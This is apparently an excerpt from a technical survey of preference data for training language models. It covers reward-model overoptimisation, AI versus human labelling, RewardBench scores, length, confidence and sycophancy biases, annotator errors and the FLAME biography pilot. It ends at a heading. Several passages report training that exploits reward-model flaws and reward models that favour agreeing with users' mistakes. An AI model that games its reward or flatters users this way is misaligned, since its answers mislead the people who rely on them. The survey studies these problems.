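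There is also a limit to how much quality anyone can get out of an imperfect score. The founding study, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), used one reward model in place of people and trained others to imitate it. As optimisation against an imitation continued, true reward rose at first and then fell. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the limit depends on the number of comparisons behind the reward model:

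$$\text{gain in true quality} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here σ is the spread in quality among possible answers, *K* measures how far the model has moved from its starting point, *M* is the number of comparisons, and *p* is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. If *p* is 1%, the gain is at most 3.3σ with 10,000 comparisons and 4.5σ with a million, so a hundred times as much data raises the limit by little more than a third. With 10,000 comparisons, the limit stops rising once *K* passes about 5.3, and moving the model further only adds to the risk of overoptimisation. The predicted shape closely fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, although these again used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people.

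### RLAIF: AI labels against human labels

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, researchers at Google trained otherwise similar models on AI labels and on human labels, then asked people which answers they preferred. The names stand for reinforcement learning from AI feedback and from human feedback. The main labeller was PaLM 2 L, a large Google model from 2023, and it compared two texts at a time:

1. The prompt contained the instructions, the context and the two candidate texts, and asked the model to explain which was better.
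2. The researchers added the explanation to the prompt and read off the probabilities that the model's next word would be "1" or "2".
3. They repeated the comparison with the candidates in reverse order and averaged the results, because the order affected the verdict, especially in smaller models.

If the labeller gave a summary a 70% chance of being the better one when the pair was shown in one order and 50% when the order was reversed, the summary's label was the average, 60%. These labels were used to train a reward model, whose scores then served as the reward in reinforcement learning.

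On summaries of Reddit posts, PaLM 2 L agreed with the human label 78% of the time. Human annotators had agreed with each other on 73% to 77% of pairs, but the comparison favours PaLM 2 L because it was tested only on pairs where the human annotator had been highly confident. With the best prompts, agreement was 69% for helpfulness in dialogue and 72% for harmlessness. Asking the model for an explanation usually raised agreement by a percentage point or two, while adding worked examples lowered it for summaries and helpfulness.

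People then compared the trained models. The baseline had learned from example texts, without any preference training.

| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI labels preferred to baseline | 71% | 63% |
| Human labels preferred to baseline | 73% | 64% |
| AI labels preferred to human labels | 50% | 52% |

None of the differences between AI and human labels in this table is statistically significant. AI labels did better on harmlessness, where people rated 88% of the resulting model's replies harmless, compared with 76% for human labels and 64% for the baseline. Both kinds of training made summaries longer, but the gains over the baseline remained after correcting for length.

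Replacing the large labeller with the smallest PaLM 2 model cut agreement with people on summaries from 78% to 63%, but people still preferred the resulting model to the baseline 68% of the time, close to the 71% for the large labeller. One likely explanation is that a reward model trained on thousands of labels averages out many of their random errors, though it can't average out an error that every label shares. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), a review, describes human feedback as noisy but fairly unbiased and AI feedback as less noisy but more biased, so an AI labeller with a flawed standard will apply it consistently.

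These results don't carry over easily to long-form question answering. A labeller can check a summary against the post it summarizes, but judging an explanation of why bread goes stale requires knowledge of the cause.

### UltraFeedback: four ratings for every answer

In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) used AI labels on a much larger and more varied set of requests. They collected 63,967 instructions from six public datasets and had each one answered by four models drawn at random from a pool of 17, which ranged from GPT-4 to small open models. GPT-4 then rated the 255,864 answers from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty (whether an answer expresses uncertainty where it should) and helpfulness.

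GPT-4 rated the four answers to each instruction together, using written criteria for each score and giving a reason for each rating. In a separate step, it wrote a critique of each answer and gave it an overall score. The resulting dataset has about 340,000 preference pairs.

To train a reward model on these ratings, Cui and colleagues averaged the four aspects, so truthfulness is a quarter of the score. An answer rated 2 for truthfulness and 5 for the other three aspects averages 4.25, which is higher than an answer rated 4 for all four. A developer who cares most about facts could use the truthfulness rating alone, but GPT-4 had no search engine, so on many questions that rating depended on what it had learned in training.

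Three students compared 400 pairs of answers and could call a tie, so chance agreement was 33%. On these pairs, GPT-4 agreed with a single student 59.7% of the time on average, about as often as the students agreed with each other (55% to 58%). It agreed with their majority verdict 68.6% of the time.

GPT-4 and the students disagreed more on individual test sets than the averages suggest. On 266 of the pairs, Cui and colleagues compared how often each preferred their trained model to its rivals. The model's overall win rate was 67% with GPT-4 as judge and 64% with the students. But on one of the three test sets, its win rate was 61% with GPT-4 and 46% with the students, while on another it was 57% with GPT-4 and 68% with the students.

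UltraFeedback has other known faults. The overall scores, which GPT-4 gave to one answer at a time, were less useful than the ratings by aspect. A reward model trained with the overall scores agreed with people 62.0% of the time on WebGPT, a set of human comparisons of answers to questions, while one trained with the aspect ratings agreed 65.2% of the time. On reasoning problems, GPT-4 marked the trained model down more often than the students did, and the students' judgements better matched an expert's answer key. Cui and colleagues also warn that AI feedback can favour certain lengths, styles and positions. Because the instructions include questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, a model trained on UltraFeedback may have an unfair advantage on that test.

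### RewardBench 2

Developers now choose reward models partly by their scores on benchmarks. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is one such benchmark, with 1,865 prompts in six categories. In most categories, the reward model has to score one good answer above three bad ones, so random guessing gets 25%.

The factuality category has 475 questions from real users of chatbots. Some of the wrong answers are ordinary model errors, and others come from models that the researchers told to include subtle mistakes. Two language models independently judged the accuracy of each answer, and the researchers used only answers on which both agreed. This makes the labels cleaner, but it excludes answers with errors that only one model could spot, and an answer with an error that both missed would be labelled correct.

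The best factuality score in the 2025 results was 87.2%, from an AI judge with 72 billion parameters. Skywork-Reward-V2, an open reward model with 8 billion parameters, had the highest overall score and got 84.6% on factuality. General models prompted as judges ranged from 67.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 82.7% for Claude Opus 4. All of these models have since been superseded. Scoring one bad answer too high is enough to fail a question, so Skywork's 84.6% means that it misranked about 5% to 15% of the individual pairs.

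To test whether these scores predict anything useful, Malik and colleagues also had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers on seven tests, mostly of maths, coding and general instructions. The benchmark's average score correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the picks, and of its six categories, factuality was the best predictor. That's encouraging for labelling, because developers get the chosen answer in a preference pair by picking the best of several. However, the correlation was weaker on PopQA, a test of short factual questions and the closest of the seven to factual question answering.

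Scores on the benchmark were much less predictive of results after reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained a model with each of 17 reward models. Reward models that scored from about 50 to 68 gave similar results, roughly equal to DPO on the same preference data. Some of the highest scorers did much worse, because they had been built from a different base model than the model being trained or had learned from different kinds of prompts. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had found that, among top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench went with poorer results after training.

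### Tests on longer answers

Most benchmarks use fairly short texts. Huang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Long-form RewardBench*, tested more than 20 reward models and judges on longer ones, including answers to just over 220 Quora questions. The good answers to these questions averaged 1,463 tokens and the bad ones 1,013. The task was again to pick one good answer out of four.

Most of the top models were right on only 50% to 61% of the Quora questions. GPT-4.1 scored 58.0% and Claude Opus 4 scored 57.1%. Two Skywork-Reward-V2 models scored much higher, at 87.5% and 85.9%, but both scored under 58% on answers based on retrieved documents, where several other models scored over 70%.

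GPT-4o wrote criteria for each question and scored the answers against them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro confirmed the choice. No person labelled these questions. Yet when GPT-4o picked the best of the four answers directly, it matched the labels only 46.5% of the time. A low score may therefore mean that a judge weighs qualities differently from GPT-4o's criteria, so the results don't show that reward models fail on two in five long answers. The good answers were also much longer on average, which could help a reward model that favours length. Huang, He and colleagues reply that detail is a virtue in long answers. It often is, but the benchmark can't separate detail from padding.

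Judges usually did much worse when they scored each answer separately than when they picked the best of the four. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 58.0% to 20.3% on the Quora questions, largely because judges often gave several answers the same score and the benchmark counted ties as failures. Developers who label pairs with an AI judge should generally have it compare the answers side by side.

A second experiment controlled for length by comparing two versions of each answer, one with false statements inserted and the other with similar true statements in the same places. The original answers were 1,000 to 8,000 tokens long. GPT-4o detected the errors less often as answers grew longer, and it was weakest on errors in the middle. An older Skywork reward model was less sensitive to length but did best when the errors came near the end. Two labellers with the same average accuracy may therefore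 detect errors in different parts of an answer.

### What the scores reward besides accuracy

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models for sensitivity to length. For each maths problem, they compared a wrong answer with two versions of a correct one, a concise version of about 170 words and a padded version of about 480. An unbiased model should score the correct answer higher equally often whether it is concise or padded. An older reward model from the OpenAssistant project did so much more often when the correct answer was padded. Several newer models did so less often, sometimes scoring a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length and seem to have overcorrected. Developers therefore have to measure a reward model's length bias, since they can't assume it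 favours long answers.

Formatting has a strong effect too. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to change one feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible, then had three people judge each of 100 pairs per feature. Reward models preferred the version with a list 89.5% of the time. But people mostly liked the lists as well, and the models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of these pairs, compared with more than 50% for jargon and for vagueness (many general statements in place of a few specific ones). For long answers, vagueness may be the more serious problem, because a claim such as "exercise supports health" is hard for any fact checker to mark as false.

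A confident tone also raises the score. When Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. All five also scored wrong answers higher without a hedge than with one. AI judges have a similar bias. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), adding hedges to a stronger model's answers switched more than 30% of judges' preferences to a weaker model's answers. Training on such labels would teach a model to omit hedges, even where they are justified.

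Fein and colleagues measured agreement with the user by adding a suggested answer only to questions that the reward model got right without one.

| Reward model | Agrees with a wrong suggestion | Agrees with a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| Allen Institute Llama 8B | 58% | nearly 100% |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen 0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-V2 Llama 8B | 31% | 89% |
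| Skywork-V2 Qwen 8B | 24% | 96% |

Skywork-V2 Llama 8B, the reward model with the top overall score on RewardBench 2, still favoured answers that agreed with the user's mistake in nearly a third of cases, on questions with short, checkable answers. Long-form questions often contain the mistake themselves, as in "Why does the refrigerator keep bread fresh for longer?", and a reward model with this bias could score an answer that explains the false premise higher than one that corrects it.

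Rewards designed for factual accuracy can also have this kind of problem. Amatya and colleagues found that one such reward rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims in a biography, while another gave shorter answers higher scores. The reward in FLAME, a method that relies partly on a model judging its own answers, ranked the untrained model's answers above the trained model's.

### Correcting the scores

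The simplest remedy for length bias is to subtract a penalty for every token. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested what happens to a model trained on the adjusted score:

$$r_{\text{adjusted}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{number of tokens in } y}{100}$$

With λ = 4, an answer that is 50 tokens longer loses two points. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model by reinforcement learning with λ set to 0, 4 and 8, four times each. The penalty made answers shorter, but it also made the model express more confidence and get fewer open-ended trivia questions right, neither of which happened without the penalty. They argue that a reward model's biases are linked, so when length no longer raises the reward, training exploits the next easiest feature.

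Lamparth and colleagues also proved that no score on a fixed set of test answers can distinguish a real fix from this kind of substitution. The difference appears only in the answers that a model produces, or that the adjusted score selects, after the correction. They reviewed 30 published remedies and found that none came with the evidence needed to show that a bias had gone rather than moved. As a simple precaution before training, someone building preference pairs can compare the chosen and rejected answers on length, hedging and agreement with the user, as well as on the feature the correction targeted.

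Fein and colleagues tried a more targeted correction inside the reward model. A reward model represents each answer as a long list of numbers before converting it to a score. They averaged these lists over padded answers and over concise ones, took the difference as the "length direction", and removed that component from every new answer. In tests where the reward model picked from 64 answers, the average correlation between length and score fell from 0.10 to 0.04, but the accuracy of its picks on maths problems rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. A similar correction reduced the penalty on hedged answers. It did not work for agreement with the user, because any correction that reduced agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with right ones or did other damage.

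Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained reward models on extra pairs in which the padded, vague or flattering version was the rejected answer. Averaged over the five features they studied, the models' disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, which is still almost a third of pairs. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses a harder test, made up of real comparisons in which people preferred the shorter answer even though the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. A labeller that always chose the longer answer would get every one of these wrong.

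None of these corrections gives a labeller knowledge it lacks. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) proposes an AI judge that first decides from memory. If it is confident, its verdict stands. If not, it searches the web and judges again, and if it is still unsure, it gives no verdict. The method is designed to keep the error rate among accepted verdicts below a chosen limit. When building preference pairs, abstaining would remove some questions, probably the hardest ones. Searching only when the judge is unsure saves money, but the judge would not check errors it was confident about, such as the belief that refrigerators keep bread fresh.

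## Comparing automatic judges with people on long answers: two preference datasets

Benchmarks for reward models often use other language models' judgments as the correct answers, so a high score may only mean that the reward model agrees with another model. Two datasets instead record people's choices between long answers. One is small and relies partly on paid experts, while the other has 1.3 million pairs, nearly all from votes on internet forums. In both, the best automatic judges match the human choice only about 70% of the time, and it's hard to tell how much of the remaining 30% is due to errors by the judges.

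### Thirteen experts

For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues hired 13 people with degrees in seven fields, from biology to law. These experts chose the better of two answers to each of 140 questions from Reddit and explained each choice in a paragraph. For 75 questions, one answer came from GPT-3 and the other was a highly upvoted human answer. For the other 65, people had written both answers, and one had more upvotes. Each comparison took 15 to 30 minutes and cost $3.25.

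The experts preferred GPT-3's answers 61.8% of the time on average across seven fields, but the fields differed in size. Across all 145 judgements, they preferred GPT-3's answers 78 times, or 54%. The rate was 90% in economics and law but only 24% in history, where the human answers were much longer.

Four of the fields had more than one expert. Xu and colleagues measured agreement in these fields with Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.40 in economics, 0.50 in physics, 0.52 in biology and 0.65 in history. Two experts picked the same answer about 80% of the time.

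Many of the disagreements came from different priorities. One answer to a question about how a speaker can vibrate at several frequencies at once compared sound to ocean waves running into each other. A physics expert rejected it because ocean waves are transverse and sound waves are longitudinal. Another chose it because the comparison made the idea easy to follow. Experts could also agree for different reasons. Two biology experts preferred the same answer about how sperm come to carry an X or a Y chromosome, one for its clear example and the other for its detail.

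Xu and colleagues also compared 50 of the experts' explanations with 50 from crowd workers who had judged answers by WebGPT, an OpenAI system that searched the web. Experts mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and crowd workers 20 times. Completeness decided 12 of the experts' choices and six of the crowd workers' choices. Crowd workers cared more than experts about conciseness and specific details. Ease of understanding was the most common deciding factor in both groups. The groups judged different questions, which may explain some of these differences.

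### Twelve metrics and some simple baselines

Xu and colleagues then tested 12 automatic metrics on 3,478 human choices about overall quality, which came from their own experts, WebGPT's crowd workers and an earlier study by Krishna and colleagues. Some metrics measured similarity to a reference answer, and others were language models trained on WebGPT's human choices. The table compares the best metric for each set with two rules that need no understanding of the text.

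| Answers compared | Pairs | Choose the longer answer | Choose the human answer | Best metric | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert set | 129 | 68% | – | 69% | 80% |
| WebGPT, human against model | 637 | 52% | 61% | 62% | 73% |
| WebGPT, model against model | 1,923 | 57% | – | 61% | 73% |
| Krishna, human against model | 419 | 61% | 81% | 63% | not measured |
| Krishna, model against model | 370 | 48% | – | 62% | not measured |

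On the expert set, a fine-tuned GPT-3 beat a word count by one percentage point, a difference of one or two pairs out of 129. The comparisons between two model answers are the most relevant to self-generated pairs. In WebGPT's comparisons of this kind, the best metric was 4 points above the length rule and 12 points below the rate of agreement between people.

Metrics did somewhat better on single qualities, though not consistently. Xu and colleagues had 854 comparisons for coherence and 469 for factual accuracy. On coherence, always choosing the human answer was right 70% of the time for WebGPT and 87% for Krishna and colleagues' data, more often than any metric. On WebGPT's accuracy comparisons, a metric designed to check an answer against source documents was right 69% of the time, compared with 57% for choosing the longer answer. But WebGPT's workers judged whether the retrieved documents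 supported an answer, while Krishna and colleagues' workers judged whether it was true and could search Wikipedia. The 69% therefore measures how often the metric agreed with workers about support from a given set of documents, which may be wrong.

These metrics predate modern AI judges. In a side test, Xu and colleagues prompted a later GPT-3 model to choose between answers on 49 questions where all the experts in a field had agreed. The model agreed with the experts on 40 of them, or 82%. Unanimous cases are presumably easier, so this figure isn't comparable with the 69%.

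### What a forum vote measures

Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) assembled a far larger set, *LFQA-HP-1M*, with 1.3 million pairs covering about 300,000 questions. They combined Xu and colleagues' collection with Chatbot Arena, where users compare two chatbots' replies, and SHP-2, which infers preferences from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange. They then used Llama-4 to filter out prompts that didn't call for a long explanation. Xu and colleagues' collection and Chatbot Arena could have supplied only about 50,000 pairs between them, so at least 95% of the pairs must come from forum votes.

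SHP-2 infers that people prefer a later comment to an earlier one when the later comment has a higher score. This avoids favoring a comment just because it had more time to collect votes. But voters may not have read both comments, and nobody asked them which one better answered the question. They may upvote a joke or an opinion they share, and readers who came to learn about a subject usually can't tell whether a confident explanation is correct.

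When Xu and colleagues' experts compared two human answers, they chose the one with more upvotes in 74 of 115 judgements, or 64%. If that rate held for SHP-2, an AI judge that always agreed with an expert would match the votes only about 64% of the time. Such weak labels could also help explain why the models that Banerjee and colleagues trained on SHP did worse than untrained ones.

Forum pairs also differ from most training pairs in that people wrote both answers. Good results on them show that a judge can compare Reddit comments, which vary far more in style and effort than several answers from one model.

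### Nine scores and a linear model

Jahan and colleagues drew a sample of 5,074 pairs, about 70% of them from forums, and had software score every answer on nine qualities. They then fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the human choice from the differences between the two answers' scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{9} w_k\,[\,s_k(A) - s_k(B)\,]\Big)$$

Here *s_k* is an answer's score on quality *k*, and *w_k* is the weight that the regression gives to that quality.

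| Quality | Source of the score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Prompted language model | 0.591 |
| Completeness | Prompted language model | 0.407 |
| Conciseness | Density of content words | 0.175 |
| Use of examples | Prompted language model | 0.121 |
| Fluency | Prompted language model | 0.092 |
| Factual accuracy | VeriScore | 0.052 |
| Specificity | Small classifier | 0.042 |
| Grammar | Grammar checker | −0.038 |
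| Relevance | Prompted language model | −0.308 |

Coherence and completeness predicted people's choices most strongly. Jahan and colleagues call the influence of factual accuracy moderate, but its weight implies a smaller effect. On the 1-to-5 scale they describe for such scores, going from no supported claims to all claims supported would raise an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 55%, all else equal. One extra point for coherence would raise it from 50% to 64%.

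People may care about accuracy more than VeriScore's weight suggests, because its verdicts are noisy and random error in a score pulls that score's weight towards zero. Relevance can have a negative weight even if people like relevant answers. Its score probably overlaps with those for coherence and completeness, which come from similar prompts, and a regression can give one of several overlapping scores a negative weight to offset the others. Jahan and colleagues suggest that long, wordy answers may have scored well on relevance and still lost.

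The regression matched the human choice on 68.3% of the test pairs. Gemini 2.5 Flash also got 68.3%, Llama-4 Scout 68.4% and GPT-4o 69.4%, or 69.8% with definitions of the nine qualities in its prompt. With about 1,400 test pairs, differences this small could easily be chance. (All three judges are now well behind the best models.)

Jahan and colleagues take the result as evidence that a simple, transparent model can match an AI judge. The model's final step is simple, but five of its nine inputs come from prompting a language model, and VeriScore also uses one. The paper also doesn't report how often the longer answer was preferred, which would have been a useful baseline because length alone reached 68% on Xu and colleagues' expert set.

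### Order, length, cycles and typos

Swapping the order of the two answers changed the judges' accuracy very little. It fell by about two points for Gemini and Llama and rose by half a point for GPT-4o. But accuracy can stay level while many verdicts change, as long as new mistakes replace old ones. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, tested three newer open models on a different set of human preferences and found that they reversed their choice on 24% to 45% of pairs after a swap. Anyone using an AI judge as a labeller should therefore run both orders and discard or average the conflicting verdicts.

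To examine length, Jahan and colleagues looked at the pairs where a judge disagreed with the human label. GPT-4o chose the longer answer in 248 of these pairs and the shorter in 171. Gemini's split was 248 to 184. Llama's was 232 to 199, a difference that could be due to chance.

A judge can also contradict itself by preferring A to B, B to C, and then C to A. If the answers have a true ranking, at least one of these labels must be wrong. Once a judge has preferred A to B and B to C, choosing randomly between A and C would complete the cycle half the time. GPT-4o produced cycles in 4.7% of tests, Llama in 12.2% and Gemini in 15.3%. Scoring each answer separately rules out cycles, but judges then tend to give tied scores.

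Finally, Jahan and colleagues altered the answers with two programs designed to fool a smaller classifier. Replacing important words with synonyms lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 2.6%, and adding small misspellings lowered it by 10.7%, from about 69% to 62%. They treat both drops as failures, since the meaning hadn't changed. That interpretation is weaker for the misspellings, because a person might also think less of an answer full of typos, and nobody asked people to judge the altered versions.

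### Errors that annotators miss

All these accuracy figures treat the human choice as correct. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo tested that assumption in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), using news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions. One group of crowd workers rated the overall quality of 900 texts, and another marked ten kinds of error in them. Refusing to answer lowered the overall rating most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

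In a second experiment, hidden instructions made models write either confidently or cautiously. Crowd workers marked the errors again, and the researchers checked a sample of 300 texts themselves. The table shows how many texts each group judged to contain a factual error, excluding refusals.

| Instruction to the model | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
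| Confident | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers missed most of the errors and ranked the texts in reverse order, finding the fewest errors in the confident texts, where the researchers found the most. Preference labels based on their impressions would tend to reward a confident tone, as the reward models that penalised hedging did. Confidence ratings correlated with overall quality ratings at 0.68, although better answers may also sound more confident for good reasons.

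The exact size of the gap is uncertain. The researchers' sample had only about 60 texts per instruction, and they knew what they were testing for. They also combined four workers' marks by taking the most common one, so an error that only one worker noticed would disappear. Still, a fourfold difference or more is too large for these problems alone to explain.

One cause may be that the workers checked the texts too quickly. They earned 60 pence for checking two texts for errors, and the median rate was over £13 an hour, so a typical worker would have spent less than three minutes on both, even though the instructions told them to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. By comparison, the fact-checkers that Min and colleagues hired needed about nine minutes for one biography.

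Workers' overall impression of a response also affected how they judged its facts. When Hosking and colleagues showed workers a response to a different prompt, the workers marked it down for factual errors as well as irrelevance, even though the instructions said to judge facts regardless of the request.

### Experts with sources

One reply is that hurried crowd work is a poor example of human judgement. Hosking and colleagues themselves recommend trained, well-paid annotators and more careful ways of combining their verdicts. A specialist who spends 20 minutes with the sources is doing a different task from someone who quickly chooses between two texts. *JudgmentBench* (2026) reports a median of 1.92 minutes for such choices. Its annotators picked the higher-quality text 66.9% of the time, and about two thirds of their advantage over chance was associated with length.

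Crowd workers and experts can label the same pair differently. Jha used MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowd workers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 pairs. On the 2,885 pairs where the members of each group agreed with each other, the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. The three AI judges that Jha tested agreed with the crowd workers more often than with the experts, by 4 to 7 percentage points. A developer who reports that a judge agrees with people therefore needs to say whether those people were crowd workers or experts. Both groups' labels gave the same ranking of six models, but preference training uses the individual labels, which sometimes differ between the groups.

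Experts also disagree with each other. The two experts in MultiPref disagreed on half of all pairs, counting cases where only one of them called a tie. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, had experts rank long research reports in computer science, which took 45 to 50 minutes for three reports. The experts agreed with each other 55.0% of the time, and an automatic score agreed with them 51.6% of the time. Ties were possible here too, so chance agreement is below 50%. Hwang and colleagues conclude that overall preferences are good for ranking systems, but testing a measure of one quality requires people to judge that quality separately.

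Careful work helps people judge factual accuracy, but it is slow. The specialists in DeepFact needed several rounds of review before their verdicts were reliable. According to *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025), hiring experts to judge long texts is notoriously difficult, and reward models and metrics already outperform non-expert raters in many cases. At Xu and colleagues' rate of $3.25 a judgement, labelling 1.3 million pairs once would cost about $4.2 million.

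An expert who has checked the sources is therefore the better standard for judging facts. Quick choices by ordinary readers may be more suitable for judging clarity, since the answer is meant to help them.

### What wrong labels teach a model

The effect of label errors on training depends on whether they follow a pattern. Suppose careful people would prefer answer A to answer B with probability *p*, and the labeller flips their choice at random with probability *e*. A becomes the chosen answer if people prefer it and the labeller leaves the choice alone, or if they prefer B and the labeller flips it. The probability of seeing A chosen is therefore

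$$q = p(1-e) + (1-p)e = e + (1-2e)\,p$$

If *p* = 0.9 and *e* = 0.2, then *q* = 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.74. In the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between the two answers' quality scores equals the log-odds, log(*q*/(1 − *q*)). The table shows how this gap changes as errors increase.

| Chance of a flipped label | A labelled as chosen | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.20 |
| 10% | 82% | 1.52 |
| 20% | 74% | 1.05 |
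| 30% | 66% | 0.66 |
| 40% | 58% | 0.32 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |

At 20% error, the model still learns to prefer A, but less than half as strongly. With β at 0.1, DPO would settle on a rise of 10.5 in the log-probability of A relative to B, instead of 22. Even if everyone preferred A, the log-odds of a label favouring A couldn't exceed log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. A's lead over an even split also shrinks to 60% of its true size, so detecting it takes nearly three times as many pairs. More data can make up for this kind of error, provided the model trains on many similar pairs and doesn't memorise individual labels.

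Error that depends on a feature such as length is a bigger problem. Imagine a labeller that flips 5% of labels when the better answer is longer and 35% when it is shorter. If each case makes up half the data, the overall error rate is still 20%. With *p* = 0.9 as before:

| | Better answer is longer | Better answer is shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a flipped label | 5% | 35% |
| Better answer labelled as chosen | 86% | 62% |
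| Log-odds | 1.82 | 0.49 |

Let *Q* be the learned value of being better and *L* the learned value of being longer. The two cases give *Q* + *L* = 1.82 and *Q* − *L* = 0.49, so

$$Q = \frac{1.82 + 0.49}{2} \approx 1.15, \qquad L = \frac{1.82 - 0.49}{2} \approx 0.66$$

Given two equally good answers, the trained model would favour the longer one 66% of the time, and more data would only make it learn this preference more precisely. Yet both labellers match people's choices 80% of the time, so they would score equally on a test of agreement. When GPT-4o disagrees with people, it tends to choose the longer answer, which could have a similar but milder effect in training.

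### A test for replacing annotators

People disagree with each other, so there is no obvious level of agreement with them at which an AI judge becomes good enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose comparing the judge with individual annotators.

1. At least three people and the AI judge label the same 50 to 100 items.
2. The researcher sets one person aside and checks, item by item, whether that person or the AI judge better matches the remaining people.
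3. Let ρ_AI be the share of items on which the AI judge matches them at least as well as the person does, and ρ_person the share on which the person matches them at least as well as the AI judge. Ties count towards both.
4. A statistical test checks whether ρ_AI is greater than ρ_person − ε. The allowance ε reflects the higher cost of human labels. Calderon and colleagues use 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts.
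5. The researcher repeats this for every person, with a correction for running several tests. The AI judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose that on 100 items, the AI judge does better on 15, the person does better on 20, and they tie on 65. Then ρ_AI is 0.80 and ρ_person is 0.85. With ε = 0.2, the judge wins clearly, because a judge exactly at the limit would have less than a 1% chance of doing this well. With ε = 0.1, that chance is about 20%, so the judge doesn't win. Whether the judge wins on the same labels therefore depends on ε, which is how much quality the researcher will give up to save money.

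Calderon and colleagues tested six models from that period on ten datasets. None passed on MT-Bench, where experts compare pairs of chatbot conversations. GPT-4o agreed with the majority of experts 68% of the time but beat none of the three. On summaries, most models passed for coherence and relevance but failed for fluency and consistency with the source. A model that passes on one quality may therefore fail on another, so a developer who wants accurate answers should run the test on accuracy.

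The original test needs the same people to label every item, which large preference datasets rarely have. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the AI judge's label, and checks whether agreement within the group falls by more than a small margin, by default a tenth of the existing disagreement. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, judges passed 35% of the time with a standard prompt and 47% with the best prompt for each case.

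On MultiPref, agreement among people was 0.28 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding Gemini 3.1 Pro raised it to 0.33, and adding either of two GPT-5.6 models lowered it to 0.24. Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when human agreement is below 0.2. In their simulations, a judge that answered at random could pass when human agreement was below 0.1, because agreement that low is easy to match.

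Neither version can detect an error that the judge shares with the annotators. If three crowd workers and an AI judge all favor an answer that wrongly says a refrigerator keeps bread fresh, the judge will pass. A judge with a length bias could also pass if it errs no more often than a typical person. An easy extra check, which Jahan and colleagues used, is to count the judge's misses separately for pairs where people chose the longer answer and pairs where they chose the shorter one.

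## When factuality and helpfulness disagree: FLAME and F-DPO

Training a model on a labeller's choices can make it less accurate even when the labeller nearly always picks the more accurate answer. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) found this problem in a small experiment with biographies, then designed a training method for general assistants, which have to write stories and give advice as well as state facts. They used models from Meta's Llama-2 family, which is now several generations old, but the problem concerns how preference pairs work and has appeared in newer models too.

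### The biography pilot

The pilot used the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 before any instruction training, with five sample biographies in the prompt to show the format. The model wrote ten biographies for each of 495 people from memory, and ten more with Wikipedia passages in the prompt. Lin and colleagues trained copies of the model on these biographies in four ways, then had each copy write from memory about the 183 people in the FActScore dataset.

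| Model | Chosen biographies | Rejected biographies | FActScore | Correct / incorrect claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, from memory | – | – | 39.1 | 14.4 / 22.0 |
| Untrained, with retrieval | – | – | 55.4 | 18.6 / 15.9 |
| Supervised training | From memory | – | 37.9 | 13.4 / 21.8 |
| Supervised training | With retrieval | – | 35.7 | 13.5 / 23.7 |
| DPO | From memory, higher FActScore | From memory, lower FActScore | 41.6 | 15.4 / 20.7 |
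| DPO | With retrieval | From memory | 23.5 | 12.7 / 34.9 |

The result in the last row is surprising because the biographies written with retrieval were much more accurate on average, so most of those labels should have been right. Yet the trained model made 13 more errors per biography than the untrained one, and fewer correct claims. It also made about 48 claims per biography, while both sets of training biographies averaged around 35, so it was doing more than copying the length of the chosen answers.

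FActScore both ranked the self-generated pairs and graded the result, which may have inflated the 41.6 slightly but can't explain the 23.5. Gu and colleagues later ran a test that used a reference document for only the chosen answers, and it failed in the same way.

### How a correct label can do harm

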